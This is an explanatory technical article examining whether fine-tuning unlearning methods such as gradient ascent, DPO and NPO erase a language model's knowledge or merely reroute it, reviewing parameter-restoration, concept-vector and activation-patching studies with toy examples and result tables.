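# Dissecting fine-tuning unlearning: whether unlearning erases a language model's knowledge or reroutes it

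## How a language model stores facts and how fine-tuning tries to remove them

Fine-tuning unlearning trains a finished language model further so that it stops producing chosen knowledge. For example, a developer might take a model that answers questions about Harry Potter and train it to get worse at predicting Harry Potter text, until it answers those questions wrongly or not at all. The knowledge may then be gone, or it may remain in the model unused. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* by restoring parts of unlearned models one at a time. They concluded that the training mostly changes how strongly a model draws on its stored knowledge, and that the knowledge itself stays in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets.

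### Why remove knowledge, and what would count as success

Language models memorise parts of their training text. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) list common worries that a model may give out a social security number, reproduce passages of a novel, or help someone overcome an obstacle to making a biological weapon. They also cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act, which give people a right to have their data deleted.

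These motives call for different depths of removal. In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) match each threat to the depth it requires. They think it is enough, under ordinary conditions, for a model to stop reproducing copyrighted text. They ask for hazardous knowledge to be truly removed, because an attacker may have the weights and can do far more than ask the model questions. Whether knowledge is erased or just unused therefore matters more to someone releasing a model's weights to the public than to a novelist's publisher.

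Researchers call the data whose influence they want to remove the forget set, and the data the model should still know the retain set. A retain model is trained without the forget set, so it cannot contain knowledge learned from that set, which makes it the natural standard for true forgetting. Without that knowledge, it still writes fluent sentences and guesses, whereas a badly unlearned model may produce gibberish. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) accordingly define the goal of unlearning as a model indistinguishable from the retain model.

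Retain models are often impractical to build. For Harry Potter, someone would have to remove the books and everything written about them from the training data, then train the model again from scratch. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, avoided this by inventing 200 authors and fine-tuning a model on 20 questions and answers about each. A retain model then needed only a second, short fine-tuning run with some authors left out. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, dropped the standard of matching a retain model and required only that the new outputs differ as much as possible from the unwanted ones.

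### Four training objectives

Ordinary training lowers a loss. For a prompt x and an answer y, the loss is −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives that answer. L(forget) and L(retain) are the average losses on the forget set and the retain set.

**Gradient ascent** raises the loss on the forget set:

minimise −L(forget)

Gradient ascent runs the original training backwards, raising the model's loss on the text it is meant to forget. The loss has no upper limit, so the training has no natural stopping point. The model soon loses its general abilities too, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. When Yao and colleagues tested a small model, OPT-1.3B, the loss on harmful answers had passed 60 after about 200 batches, yet the model still produced harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches it produced only blanks or nonsense, even on harmless prompts.

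**Gradient Difference** adds a counterweight:

minimise −L(forget) + L(retain)

Maini and colleagues give this form. Hong and colleagues use the same name for a variant they credit to Yao and colleagues. Its second term penalises drift from the original model's predictions on reference text, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

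**Direct Preference Optimization** (DPO) comes from work on fitting models to human preferences. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, train on pairs of answers, one preferred (y₁) and one not (y₂). Let r(y) = log[p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)], where p₀ is the original model's probability; r(y) is positive if training has made the answer likelier and negative if it has made it less likely. Then:

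minimise −log σ(β r(y₁) − β r(y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how closely the trained model must stay to the original. Training raises the probability of y₁ and lowers that of y₂. In unlearning, y₂ is the answer from the forget set and y₁ can be a refusal such as "I don't know".

**Negative Preference Optimization** (NPO) drops the preferred answer:

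minimise −(2/β) log σ(−β r(y)), averaged over the forget set

Zhang and colleagues introduced NPO, though Hong and colleagues cite a different 2024 paper, by Zhao and colleagues, for the method. Its advantage over gradient ascent is that it makes smaller updates for examples whose answers it has already made unlikely. It multiplies each example's gradient by a weight, 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β), where p is the answer's current probability and p₀ is its probability before unlearning. The weight starts at 1. With β set to 1, it falls to about 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely than before, and to about 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. In a simplified setting, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance the model moves from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. NPO remains in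 use, for instance in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026).

All of these formulas are written in terms of output probabilities, with no term for what the weights hold, so any internal change that lowers the targeted probabilities satisfies them. Tests on outputs have the same limitation. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues used NPO with a retain term to remove 10% of the authors, and the resulting model passed a statistical comparison with the retain model that the older methods had failed. The comparison was based on the probabilities of true and false answers, which can match in two models that differ internally.

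### The residual stream, attention and the MLP layer

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Two components write to it in each layer. Attention moves information between positions, so that the state at the end of "Harry Potter's best friend is" can draw on the earlier word "Potter". The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. In the notation of Hong and colleagues:

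X(next) = X + M + A

X is the state at a position as it enters the layer, A is what attention adds, M is what the MLP layer adds, and X(next) is the state the next layer receives. After the last layer, the model turns the state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts those scores into probabilities.

The MLP layer computes its contribution in two steps:

M = f(W_K x) W_V = m W_V

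Here x is the state the MLP layer reads, a vector of d numbers. W_K is a weight matrix with n rows, so multiplying it by x gives n numbers. Applying a nonlinear function f to each of them gives m, a list of n coefficients. A common choice for f is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. W_V is a second matrix, whose n rows are the value vectors v₁ to vₙ, each with d numbers. The output is their weighted sum, m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ. In the smallest GPT-2 model, d is 768 and n is 3,072, which makes 36,864 value vectors over 12 layers. LLaMA models have three MLP matrices per layer instead of two, and Hong and colleagues treat the first two together as producing the coefficients.

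The value vectors are weights and stay the same for every input, while the model computes new coefficients for each one. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) therefore splits a value vector's effect on a word's score into two factors, the coefficient and a fixed score that depends on how well the vector lines up with that word.

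This suggests reading the MLP layer as a memory in which the rows of W_K (the keys) detect patterns in the text and the value vectors supply what tends to follow. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on a 16-layer model in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They collected the text snippets that most strongly activated each of 160 keys, and human annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key. The evidence for the values was weaker. In the lower layers, a value vector's top-ranked word almost never matched the word that followed its key's strongest snippet. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to only 3.5%, though this was far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Hundreds of value vectors were active at once in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any of them.

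The 2022 study had annotators examine the 30 words each sampled value vector promotes most. In GPT-2, they could tie 37% of those words to a recognisable concept, against 16% for random vectors. More recently, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared the value vectors favourably with the features that sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks, extract from a model's activations. The paper still treats the memory picture as one interpretation among others. The picture has support, but it is best treated as a working model because a single fact probably draws on many value vectors and more than one layer.

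### Rerouting and erasure in a toy model

Suppose an MLP layer has only two value vectors. The first adds 3 to the score of "Hermione" for each unit of its coefficient, and the second adds 2 to the score of "I don't know" (treated here as one word) for each unit of its own. When asked for the name of Harry Potter's clever friend, the original model computes the coefficients (2, 0.5). "Hermione" scores 2 × 3 = 6 and "I don't know" scores 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the model answers "Hermione".

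Suppose unlearning changes the coefficients for this question to (0.2, 3). "Hermione" falls to 0.6 and "I don't know" rises to 6. If these were the only two options, the probability of "Hermione" would drop from over 99% to under 1%. Yet both value vectors are unchanged, so any change that restores the old coefficients also restores the answer. This is rerouting, which many papers call suppression. It changes how the model uses stored knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place. Rerouting must still alter some weights to produce the new coefficients, and these may be in W_K or in earlier layers that shape x.

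Suppose instead that unlearning sets the first value vector to zero. "Hermione" then scores 0 whatever the coefficient, because any number times 0 is 0. This is erasure, which removes the knowledge from the model so that no change in how anyone uses or runs the model can bring it back. Further training on the books could still teach the fact again.

Real cases can fall in between. If training shrank the first vector's effect from 3 to 0.3, a coefficient of 20 would still give "Hermione" its old score of 6, so the fact would be weaker but not erased. If a second layer also held a vector for "Hermione", zeroing the first vector would remove only one copy, so the fact would not be erased from the model as a whole.

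### Activation patching and parameter restoration

Two techniques let researchers test which parts of a model are responsible for an output. Activation patching replaces an internal activation (a number or vector computed during a run) with the corresponding one from another run. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, illustrates it with two prompts. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and saves the activations. Running it on "The Colosseum is in" yields "Rome". The researcher then repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation is enough to influence which city the model names.

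Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying activations from a working run into a broken one shows which are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying in the other direction shows which are necessary to keep it. Activations can meet either condition without meeting the other.

To study unlearning, researchers can copy activations from the original model's run into the unlearned model's run on the same question. Parameter restoration instead puts the original model's weights back into only one part of the unlearned model. In the toy model, these two techniques distinguish rerouting from erasure. Each cell gives the score of "Hermione" first and of "I don't know" second.

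| What unlearning changed | No repair | Original coefficients patched in | Original value vectors restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients only | 0.6, 6 | 6, 1 | 0.6, 6 |
| First value vector only | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 6, 1 |
| Both | 0, 6 | 0, 1 | 0.6, 6 |

In the bottom row, unlearning has changed both parts, so neither repair alone recovers the answer. Restoring the value vectors fails here just as it does under pure rerouting, so that failure doesn't show that the value vectors are unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the general case as an AND gate, where an output needs two components at once and restoring only one has no visible effect.

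They also caution that a patched activation depends on all the earlier layers of the model it was copied from. Coefficients from layer 30 of the original model were computed using 29 earlier layers whose knowledge was intact. Patching them in can therefore add knowledge to the unlearned model as well as reveal knowledge it already had.

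## Restoring one component at a time: the 2024 experiment

Hong and colleagues wanted to explain why unlearned models do well on tests of their outputs. Every layer adds an attention output A and an MLP output m W_V to the residual stream, so they considered three possible causes:

1. The coefficients m have changed, so the model draws on its value vectors differently.
2. The value vectors in W_V have changed, and with them the knowledge they hold.
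3. The attention outputs A have changed, so less information about the target reaches the position where the model answers.

The 2024 experiment tested each cause by undoing it in the unlearned model and checking whether the original output returned. It used activation patching for the coefficients and the attention outputs, and parameter restoration for the value vectors. Each test left the other two components alone, although later layers could still react to the repair.

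Hong and colleagues ignored the normalisation layers, which rescale the model's state, and the unembedding matrix, which turns the final state into word scores. Unlearning had barely changed either, and their cosine similarity to the original weights was above 0.999. The paper lists this omission as a limitation, since small changes might still matter. A similarity of 0.999 allows a change about 4.5% as large as the matrix.

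### Models, texts and questions

The experiment used two models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, each with 32 layers and about seven billion weights. For each model, Hong and colleagues took 10 well-known concepts from ConceptVectors, a benchmark for testing unlearning. The LLaMA concepts included Harry Potter, Star Wars and Amazon Alexa, and the OLMo concepts included eBay, the Olympic Games and diabetes. The researchers unlearned each concept separately, once with DPO and once with Gradient Difference, which gave 40 unlearned models.

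The forget texts were extracts from RedPajama, an open replication of LLaMA's training corpus, and from Dolma, the corpus behind OLMo. The aim was to remove knowledge that the models had picked up in their original training, which is harder to isolate than facts about invented authors added by a short fine-tuning run. The extracts averaged 1,515 words for LLaMA and 2,261 for OLMo. The paper reports 6,000 extracts per model in its text but 6,000 per concept in a table. For LLaMA, that means either roughly 0.9 million or 9 million words per concept. The text also gives 10 test questions per concept, while the table lists 20. Hong and colleagues checked by hand that the original models could answer the questions.

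The notebooks they released as *Dissecting FT Unlearning* (2024) contain the procedure in full:

1. The original model answers each question in up to 30 tokens, always choosing the token it rates most likely.
2. The original and the unlearned model each read the question together with that answer. The code saves their coefficients, attention outputs and logits (the scores for every token in the vocabulary, before the model converts them into probabilities).
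3. The unlearned model reads the same text again with one component restored in a block of neighbouring layers. Patched activations go in at every token position.
4. The code compares the new logits with the original model's.

Restoring a single layer might have too small an effect to see, so each block consists of five layers, a central one and two on each side. The block moves through the model one layer at a time. The block centred on the last layer covers only three layers because there are none above it.

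### The Knowledge Recovery Score

Hong and colleagues measured recovery with a Knowledge Recovery Score (KRS):

KRS = 1 − loss(restored) / loss(unlearned)

Each loss is the mean squared error against the original model's logits, which is the squared difference averaged over every token in the vocabulary. Loss(unlearned) is measured on the unlearned model, and loss(restored) on the same model after the repair. If the first is 4.0 and the second is 0.8, the KRS is 1 − 0.8/4.0 = 0.8. A repair scores 0 if it changes nothing, 1 if it restores the original logits exactly, and below 0 if it moves the logits further from the original.

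Because the errors are squared, a KRS of 0.8 sounds closer to full recovery than it is. The loss has fallen to a fifth of what it was, but the typical distance between the two sets of logits has fallen only to about 45%, the square root of a fifth.

The scores are also averages over questions, concepts and both unlearning methods. An average of 0.8 could mean that DPO and Gradient Difference both score about 0.8, or that one scores 0.95 and the other 0.65.

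### What each restoration recovered

Restoring the value vectors did almost nothing. The KRS stayed below 0.001 in both models, whichever block of layers Hong and colleagues chose.

Restoring attention outputs helped more. The KRS exceeded 0.3 from about the 15th layer onward and 0.4 from about the 27th. Restoring coefficients began to help from about the 20th layer, and the effect grew sharply near the top layers. Restoring coefficients in just the last two or three layers brought the KRS to 0.8 or more in both models. When coefficients and attention outputs were restored together, the KRS peaked above 0.9.

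These results left the role of attention unclear. An attention output can affect the answer directly, by adding to the word scores, or indirectly, by changing the input to later MLP layers and therefore their coefficients. Hong and colleagues therefore ran a stricter version of the experiment, reported in an appendix. When they restored one component, they held the other two at their unlearned values in that layer and all later ones, which blocks the indirect effect.

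| Component restored | KRS when later layers can react | KRS when the other two stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | below 0.001 | very small |
| Attention outputs | above 0.3 in middle layers, above 0.4 in deep layers | at most about 0.08 (LLaMA) and 0.2 (OLMo) |
| Coefficients of the last layers | 0.8 or more | about 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs | above 0.9 at the peak | – |

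Restoring attention had therefore helped mostly by changing the coefficients of later MLP layers. Hong and colleagues concluded that unlearning works mainly through the final layers' coefficients, and that the methods "essentially do not modify the model knowledge contained in the value vectors". They suggested, but did not test, that fine-tuning may mainly change coefficients because this adapts the model faster than rewriting the value vectors.

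The stricter test separates direct from indirect effects, but it doesn't show where in the model unlearning began. The coefficients of the last MLP layers depend on nearly everything earlier in the model, so a change to attention in layer 15 or to the MLP in layer 20 can reach the output as a change in the coefficients of layer 32. Most of the effect could therefore appear in the last layers even if its cause is much earlier.

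### Effects on unrelated questions

If unlearning works by changing coefficients near the output, it might also disturb answers on other subjects. Hong and colleagues tested four unlearning methods for this side effect: DPO, NPO, Gradient Difference, and NPO with an added KL term. After every pass through the forget texts, they asked each model questions about the target concept and 50 unrelated questions. When the target was Harry Potter, the unrelated questions included which century Shakespeare lived in.

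They used BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, to compare the model's answers before and after unlearning. As training went on, BLEU fell on the target questions, as intended, but also on the unrelated ones.

Hong and colleagues describe this as damage to the models' unrelated capabilities, but the BLEU scores show only that the answers changed. A model that used to reply "Shakespeare lived in the 16th and 17th centuries" and now replies "He was born in 1564 and died in 1616" would score badly without having forgotten anything. Counting correct answers would have distinguished lost knowledge from new wording.

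Hong and colleagues also did not test their proposed cause of the side effects, altered coefficients in the last layers, because they ran the restorations only on questions about the target concepts. They could have patched the original late coefficients into the unlearned models on the Shakespeare questions and checked whether the old answers came back. The side effects could instead come from the forget texts. Many of the words in a 1,500-word extract that mentions Harry Potter are ordinary English, so training a model to assign the whole extract a low probability could disturb its general use of language, whichever layers change.

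### What patching from the original model can prove

The central claim, that the knowledge stays in the model, rests mostly on the late coefficients. The experiment's design limits how strongly these coefficients can support the claim.

The main difficulty is that late coefficients copied from the original model may supply the answer instead of uncovering it in the unlearned model. Suppose the toy model also has an early value vector that adds a signal for "Hermione" whenever the text asks about Harry Potter's clever friend. A late MLP layer detects the signal and computes a coefficient of 2, which its own value vector turns into a score of 2 × 3 = 6 for the word. If unlearning deletes the early value vector, the signal disappears, and the late coefficient and the score both drop to 0. Copying the coefficient of 2 from the original model brings the score back to 6, even though the unlearned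 model no longer links the question to the name. The late layer can still produce the word "Hermione", but a model could have learned to do that from *The Winter's Tale*.

Restoring value vectors should catch the simplest case of this kind. Once the early vector was restored, the signal would return, the late coefficient would rise to 2 by itself, and the KRS would be high. Hong and colleagues saw no such recovery in any block of layers, which is evidence against a deletion confined to a few neighbouring layers of value vectors. But they restored at most five layers at a time. If training had weakened copies of a fact across 15 layers, repairing five might recover little. Restoring all 32 layers of value vectors at once would have avoided this problem. The test would also miss a deletion if the early coefficients had changed as well, as the toy model showed. To address that, they could have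 restored all the value vectors together with the original coefficients, and compared the result with restoring the coefficients alone.

The most useful control would have been a retain model, in this case one that had never been trained on text about Harry Potter. If patching the original model's late coefficients into it also gave a KRS near 0.8, the score could not be evidence of leftover knowledge, because the retain model would have none. A KRS near 0.2 would make the 0.8 in unlearned models much stronger evidence that knowledge remained. Hong and colleagues had no such model, and making one would have been very expensive because the knowledge came from the original training run. Lee and colleagues later used a retain model as the baseline for their Unlearning Depth Score, which patches in the opposite direction, from the unlearned model into the original.

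The experiment shows where the effect of unlearning reaches the output, but not which weights are responsible. The coefficients could have changed because fine-tuning altered W_K in the same layer, the attention weights, or weights in any earlier layer, including earlier value vectors. Hong and colleagues never restored W_K by itself, and they restored attention through its outputs, not its weights.

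Hong and colleagues treat the value vectors as where knowledge is stored and the coefficients as how the model retrieves it. But in the key-value memory view, a fact also needs a key, which connects "Harry Potter's clever friend" with "Hermione". If unlearning overwrote the key and left the value vector alone, the model could still produce the name but would have lost the connection. Whether that counts as rerouting depends on whether the connection survives elsewhere in the weights, and finding the value vectors intact doesn't show whether it does.

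The KRS also adds some uncertainty, because it compares logits rather than answers. In the toy model, the original scores were 6 for "Hermione" and 1 for "I don't know", and rerouting changed them to 0.6 and 6. A repair that brought them to 3.4 and 3.6 would have a KRS of 0.75, but the model would still answer "I don't know". The KRS can also fall when the model's answers stay the same, because adding the same number to every logit raises the loss but leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

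*Dissecting FT Unlearning* also never required the restored models to answer a question unaided. It supplied the earlier tokens of the original model's answer at each step, so a model predicting "Skywalker" might already have "Luke" in its input. The code takes the logits at the positions of the answer's tokens, and each set of logits predicts the next token. The score therefore leaves out the first token of the answer, the only one that a model must predict from the question alone. Letting the restored models write their own answers, and marking those right or wrong, would have been a more direct test of recovered knowledge.

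For the same reasons, patching is not much of a threat in practice. Hong and colleagues describe the unlearned models as vulnerable to recovery attacks on their activations, but their own procedure needs the original model's activations for the question being asked, and anyone who has the original model can just ask it. A practical attack would have to find suitable coefficients without those activations.

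Part of the claim holds despite these objections. The late value vectors in the unlearned models still produce something close to the original output when given the original coefficients. If training had deleted or scrambled those vectors, the original coefficients would have produced the wrong word scores, as they do in the toy model when the value vector is zero. So on average, over 10 concepts in each of two models, DPO and Gradient Difference left the last layers' value vectors largely usable. This is good evidence against erasure in those vectors, but much weaker evidence about the middle layers, where Hong and colleagues, following earlier work by Geva and others, place the recall of facts.

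## Comparing weights and internal states before and after unlearning

Restoring parts of a model gives only indirect evidence of what unlearning changed. Researchers have also directly compared the model's weights before and after unlearning, and the internal states each version computes for the same question. The weights show what the model still stores, and the states show how much of it the model still retrieves.

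### Small changes to many weights

Researchers usually compare weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used it in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* to study how DPO makes GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, less toxic. They trained a linear classifier to detect toxic text from the model's final state, then picked the 128 value vectors that lined up best with the classifier's direction. Many of these vectors promote swear words or insults.

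DPO cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic value vectors' coefficients fell, but every part of the model, including those vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version.

Lee, Bai and colleagues traced this fall to tiny changes in the value vectors of earlier layers. GPT-2's nonlinear function gives an inactive value vector a slightly negative coefficient instead of zero, so changing that vector still has a small effect. Across thousands of vectors, these effects together shifted the residual stream away from the patterns that the toxic vectors' keys detect. Multiplying seven of those keys by ten brought the toxicity score back to 0.458. This is rerouting, since the toxic value vectors stayed intact, but changes to earlier value vectors helped to cause it.

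### Measuring the vectors that hold a concept

Yihuai Hong, who led the 2024 restoration experiment, also led a comparison of weights for factual knowledge. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, built the ConceptVectors benchmark around concept vectors, which are value vectors whose most promoted words clearly belong to one concept. They searched LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, each of which has 352,256 value vectors:

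1. They multiplied each value vector by the unembedding matrix to get its score for every token in the vocabulary, and used the average score to discard 30% of the vectors in each layer.
2. GPT-4 rated how clearly the 200 top-scoring tokens of each remaining vector pointed to one specialised topic. The researchers kept vectors rated above 0.85 and checked them by hand.
3. GPT-4 wrote ten questions about each concept, and the original model answered them.
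4. To check that a vector really mattered, the researchers added random noise to it and left every other weight alone. The model then answered the questions again, along with questions about five other concepts. A vector stayed in the benchmark only if the BLEU scores for its own concept and for the others ended up more than 0.2 apart.

The last step removed about a fifth of the candidates in LLaMA and a quarter in OLMo, leaving 285 vectors, 105 in LLaMA and 180 in OLMo. The Harry Potter vector, in layer 20 of LLaMA, promotes "Harry", "Hog", "wand" and "Ministry". The LLaMA vectors lie in layers 12 to 27 and the OLMo vectors in layers 8 to 28, so they cover the middle layers, where the restoration experiment's evidence was weak.

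After unlearning, Hong, Yu and colleagues compared each concept vector with its original version in three ways: by cosine similarity, by the distance between the two vectors, and by the Jaccard similarity of their top-scoring tokens. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. For lists of 200 tokens, a Jaccard similarity of 0.98 means that about 198 are the same. They also measured BLEU against the original model's own answers, so a model that answers exactly as before scores 1. These are the results for LLaMA:

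| Method | Cosine | Jaccard | BLEU, target concept | BLEU, other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| Gradient Difference | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| NPO | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| NPO with a KL term | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.195 | 0.298 |
| NPO with a KL term, training only W_V | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.245 | 0.303 |
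| MEMIT, meaningless answer | 0.924 | 0.725 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| MEMIT, maximum entropy | 0.964 | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle | 0.194 | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

MEMIT edits facts in MLP layers. One version used here replaced the right answer with a meaningless one, and the other pushed the model towards spreading its predictions evenly over the vocabulary. Needle only adds noise to the concept vector, so it shows the effect of destroying that vector alone.

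Fine-tuning barely changed the concept vectors. Judging from Needle's figures, a typical concept vector in LLaMA has a length of about 1.3. The fine-tuning methods moved it by 0.004 to 0.012, less than 1% of that length, while Needle added noise about five times as long as the vector. The results for OLMo were similar, with Jaccard similarities of 0.96 to 0.97 after fine-tuning and 0.024 after Needle.

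An earlier preprint, *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2024), gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.022 for Needle in LLaMA. That version of Needle also ran gradient ascent on the damaged vector, which cut BLEU on other concepts to 0.534.

Destroying the concept vector roughly halved BLEU on its own concept and barely affected other concepts. The model could still reproduce much of its old wording, so other weights must hold part of the knowledge. MEMIT edited about 44,000 value vectors per concept and changed the target answers far more. Hong, Yu and colleagues applied it to the layer with the concept vector and the three layers before it, which gave it some advantage.

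The fine-tuned models also changed their answers about other concepts almost as much as their answers about the target. Under Gradient Difference, the BLEU scores were 0.235 for other concepts and 0.131 for the target. Much of the apparent forgetting may therefore be a general change in how the model writes. That would explain why the concept vectors survived, but it would not show that the model had specifically suppressed them.

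The coefficients give more direct evidence. On questions about ten LLaMA concepts, the average coefficient of the concept vector was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after Gradient Difference and 1.42 after DPO. DPO clearly lowered the coefficients, but Gradient Difference lowered them by only 14%, so most of its effect on the answers probably came from elsewhere, perhaps from later layers. Most of the adversarial prompts Hong, Yu and colleagues tried raised the coefficients again, but they also raised them in the original model.

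### What near-identical vectors cannot show

Unlearning can work through the value vectors even when the cosine similarity is 0.999. Hong, Yu and colleagues trained only W_V in one model and froze all its other weights, so any change in its answers had to come from its value vectors. BLEU on the target concept fell to 0.245, yet the concept vector was as close to its original as in the other fine-tuned models.

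Small changes can have this effect if there are enough of them. Each LLaMA layer has 11,008 value vectors. If training moved each one by 0.01 in the same direction, and each had a coefficient of 0.05, their combined effect would have a length of 11,008 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 5.5. A concept vector with a length of 1.3 and a coefficient of 2.5 contributes about 3.3. Real changes will not all point in the same direction, but they can accumulate across the model's 32 layers. The benchmark measures only one vector per concept, so other value vectors may also have moved much further than the concept vectors.

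The 2024 experiment restored five layers at a time, which could miss changes spread this widely. For example, in the model where only W_V was trained, the value vectors caused the whole change, but restoring them in five layers at a time might recover very little.

The choice of concepts also limits the results. Hong, Yu and colleagues picked concepts whose vectors are easy to find and have a strong effect. They argue that erasing a concept requires, at a minimum, changing its vector. This is reasonable for these cases, but many facts may have no vector of their own. Knowledge can also sit outside the MLP layers. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) argue that most erasure methods overlook what models store in their token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model. An altered concept vector therefore wouldn't prove erasure, and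 a model may be unable to answer questions about a concept even if the vector is intact.

### How many components carry the effect

If fine-tuning worked by lowering the coefficients of a few value vectors, copying those lowered coefficients into the original model should reproduce most of its effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this with toxicity in four models. For each, they found the 256 value vectors most closely aligned with a toxicity classifier, set those vectors' coefficients in the original model to their average values after DPO, and measured how far toxicity fell.

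| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | With 256 coefficients patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

The rest of the effect came from small changes across all the MLP layers. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of the value vectors contributed less to toxicity and the others contributed more, and DPO's effect was the net result. Yang and colleagues then patched the coefficients of all the vectors that contributed less. This reduced toxicity more than DPO had in GPT-2 and Mistral, about 85% as much as DPO in Llama, and about 94% as much in Gemma.

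These results support the idea that DPO acts largely through coefficients, but they count against the idea that it suppresses a few memories by changing a few coefficients. The 2024 restoration experiment is compatible with this, because restoring the last three layers of LLaMA meant replacing about 33,000 coefficients at every token position. The high KRS therefore doesn't imply that only a few of them mattered.

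However, toxicity is a poor proxy for factual knowledge. A model can be toxic in many ways, and training can make it politer by slightly changing thousands of word choices. A model may rely on far fewer components to answer a specific question correctly, such as one whose answer is "Hermione." Needle's effect on single concepts suggests that some knowledge is more concentrated, at least among concepts chosen because they appeared to be.

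### The Unlearning Depth Score

The Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) looks at internal states instead of weights. It needs a retain model, a full model that has learned the forget set, and an unlearned model made from the full one. Lee, Kim and Jo calculate it in four steps:

1. The full model reads a question with its correct answer, and they record the log-probability it gives to each token of the key phrase, such as an author's name.
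2. They run the full model again, but at one layer they replace its state with the retain model's state at the positions where it predicts the key phrase. The average drop in log-probability is D₁. They repeat this for every layer and keep only the layers where D₁ is above 0.05.
3. They do the same with states from the unlearned model, which gives a second drop, D₂.
4. For each layer they calculate the ratio D₂/D₁, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. They then average the ratios, giving more weight to layers with a larger D₁:

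UDS = Σ(D₁ × ratio) / Σ D₁

A score of 0 means the unlearned model's states support the answer as well as the full model's do, and 1 means they support it no better than the retain model's do. The final score is the average over all questions.

In one example, the correct answer is "historical fiction" and the unlearned model was trained with DPO to say "I don't know". At layer 13, the retain model's state lowered the log-probability by 1.299, which cuts the probability of each token to about 27% of its former value. The unlearned model's state lowered it by only 0.299, which cuts the probability to about 74%. The ratio is 0.299/1.299 = 0.23, so most of the knowledge was still there. Over all layers, the score was 0.209.

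This direction of patching avoids the main weakness of the 2024 experiment, in which the original model's late coefficients could themselves carry the answer. The patched state now comes from the unlearned model, so it can't introduce knowledge that this model has lost. The full model receiving the state still has that knowledge, and its later layers might supply some of the answer, but they could do so equally when the state comes from the retain model. Dividing by D₁ therefore provides the control for this effect that the earlier experiment lacked.

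Lee, Kim and Jo tested the score on 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it. Its AUC, the chance that it correctly ranks a random pair with one model from each group, was 0.971. A score of 0.77 best separated the two groups, and they suggest it as the threshold for calling a model erased. They then scored 150 unlearned models, made with eight methods. The table gives the UDS for the best configuration of each method, which they chose for its balance of forgetting, privacy and general ability before adding UDS to the comparison.

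| Method | What the training does | UDS |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | trains the model on its own predictions, adjusted away from the forget set | 0.871 |
| AltPO | prefers plausible alternative answers | 0.816 |
| SimNPO | uses a simpler NPO that ignores the original model | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | uses DPO to prefer "I don't know" | 0.686 |
| RMU | pushes internal states towards random targets | 0.667 |
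| NPO | makes the original answers less likely | 0.619 |
| GradDiff | uses Gradient Difference | 0.515 |
| IdkNLL | uses ordinary training on "I don't know" | 0.251 |

Only UNDIAL and AltPO pass the threshold, and UNDIAL scored just 0.091 out of 1 on tests of whether a model's outputs reveal that it was trained on the forget set. Gradient Difference and DPO, the two objectives in the 2024 experiment, fall in between. The internal states of models trained with them had lost a good part of the knowledge, so it looks too strong to claim that fine-tuning generally leaves knowledge untouched.

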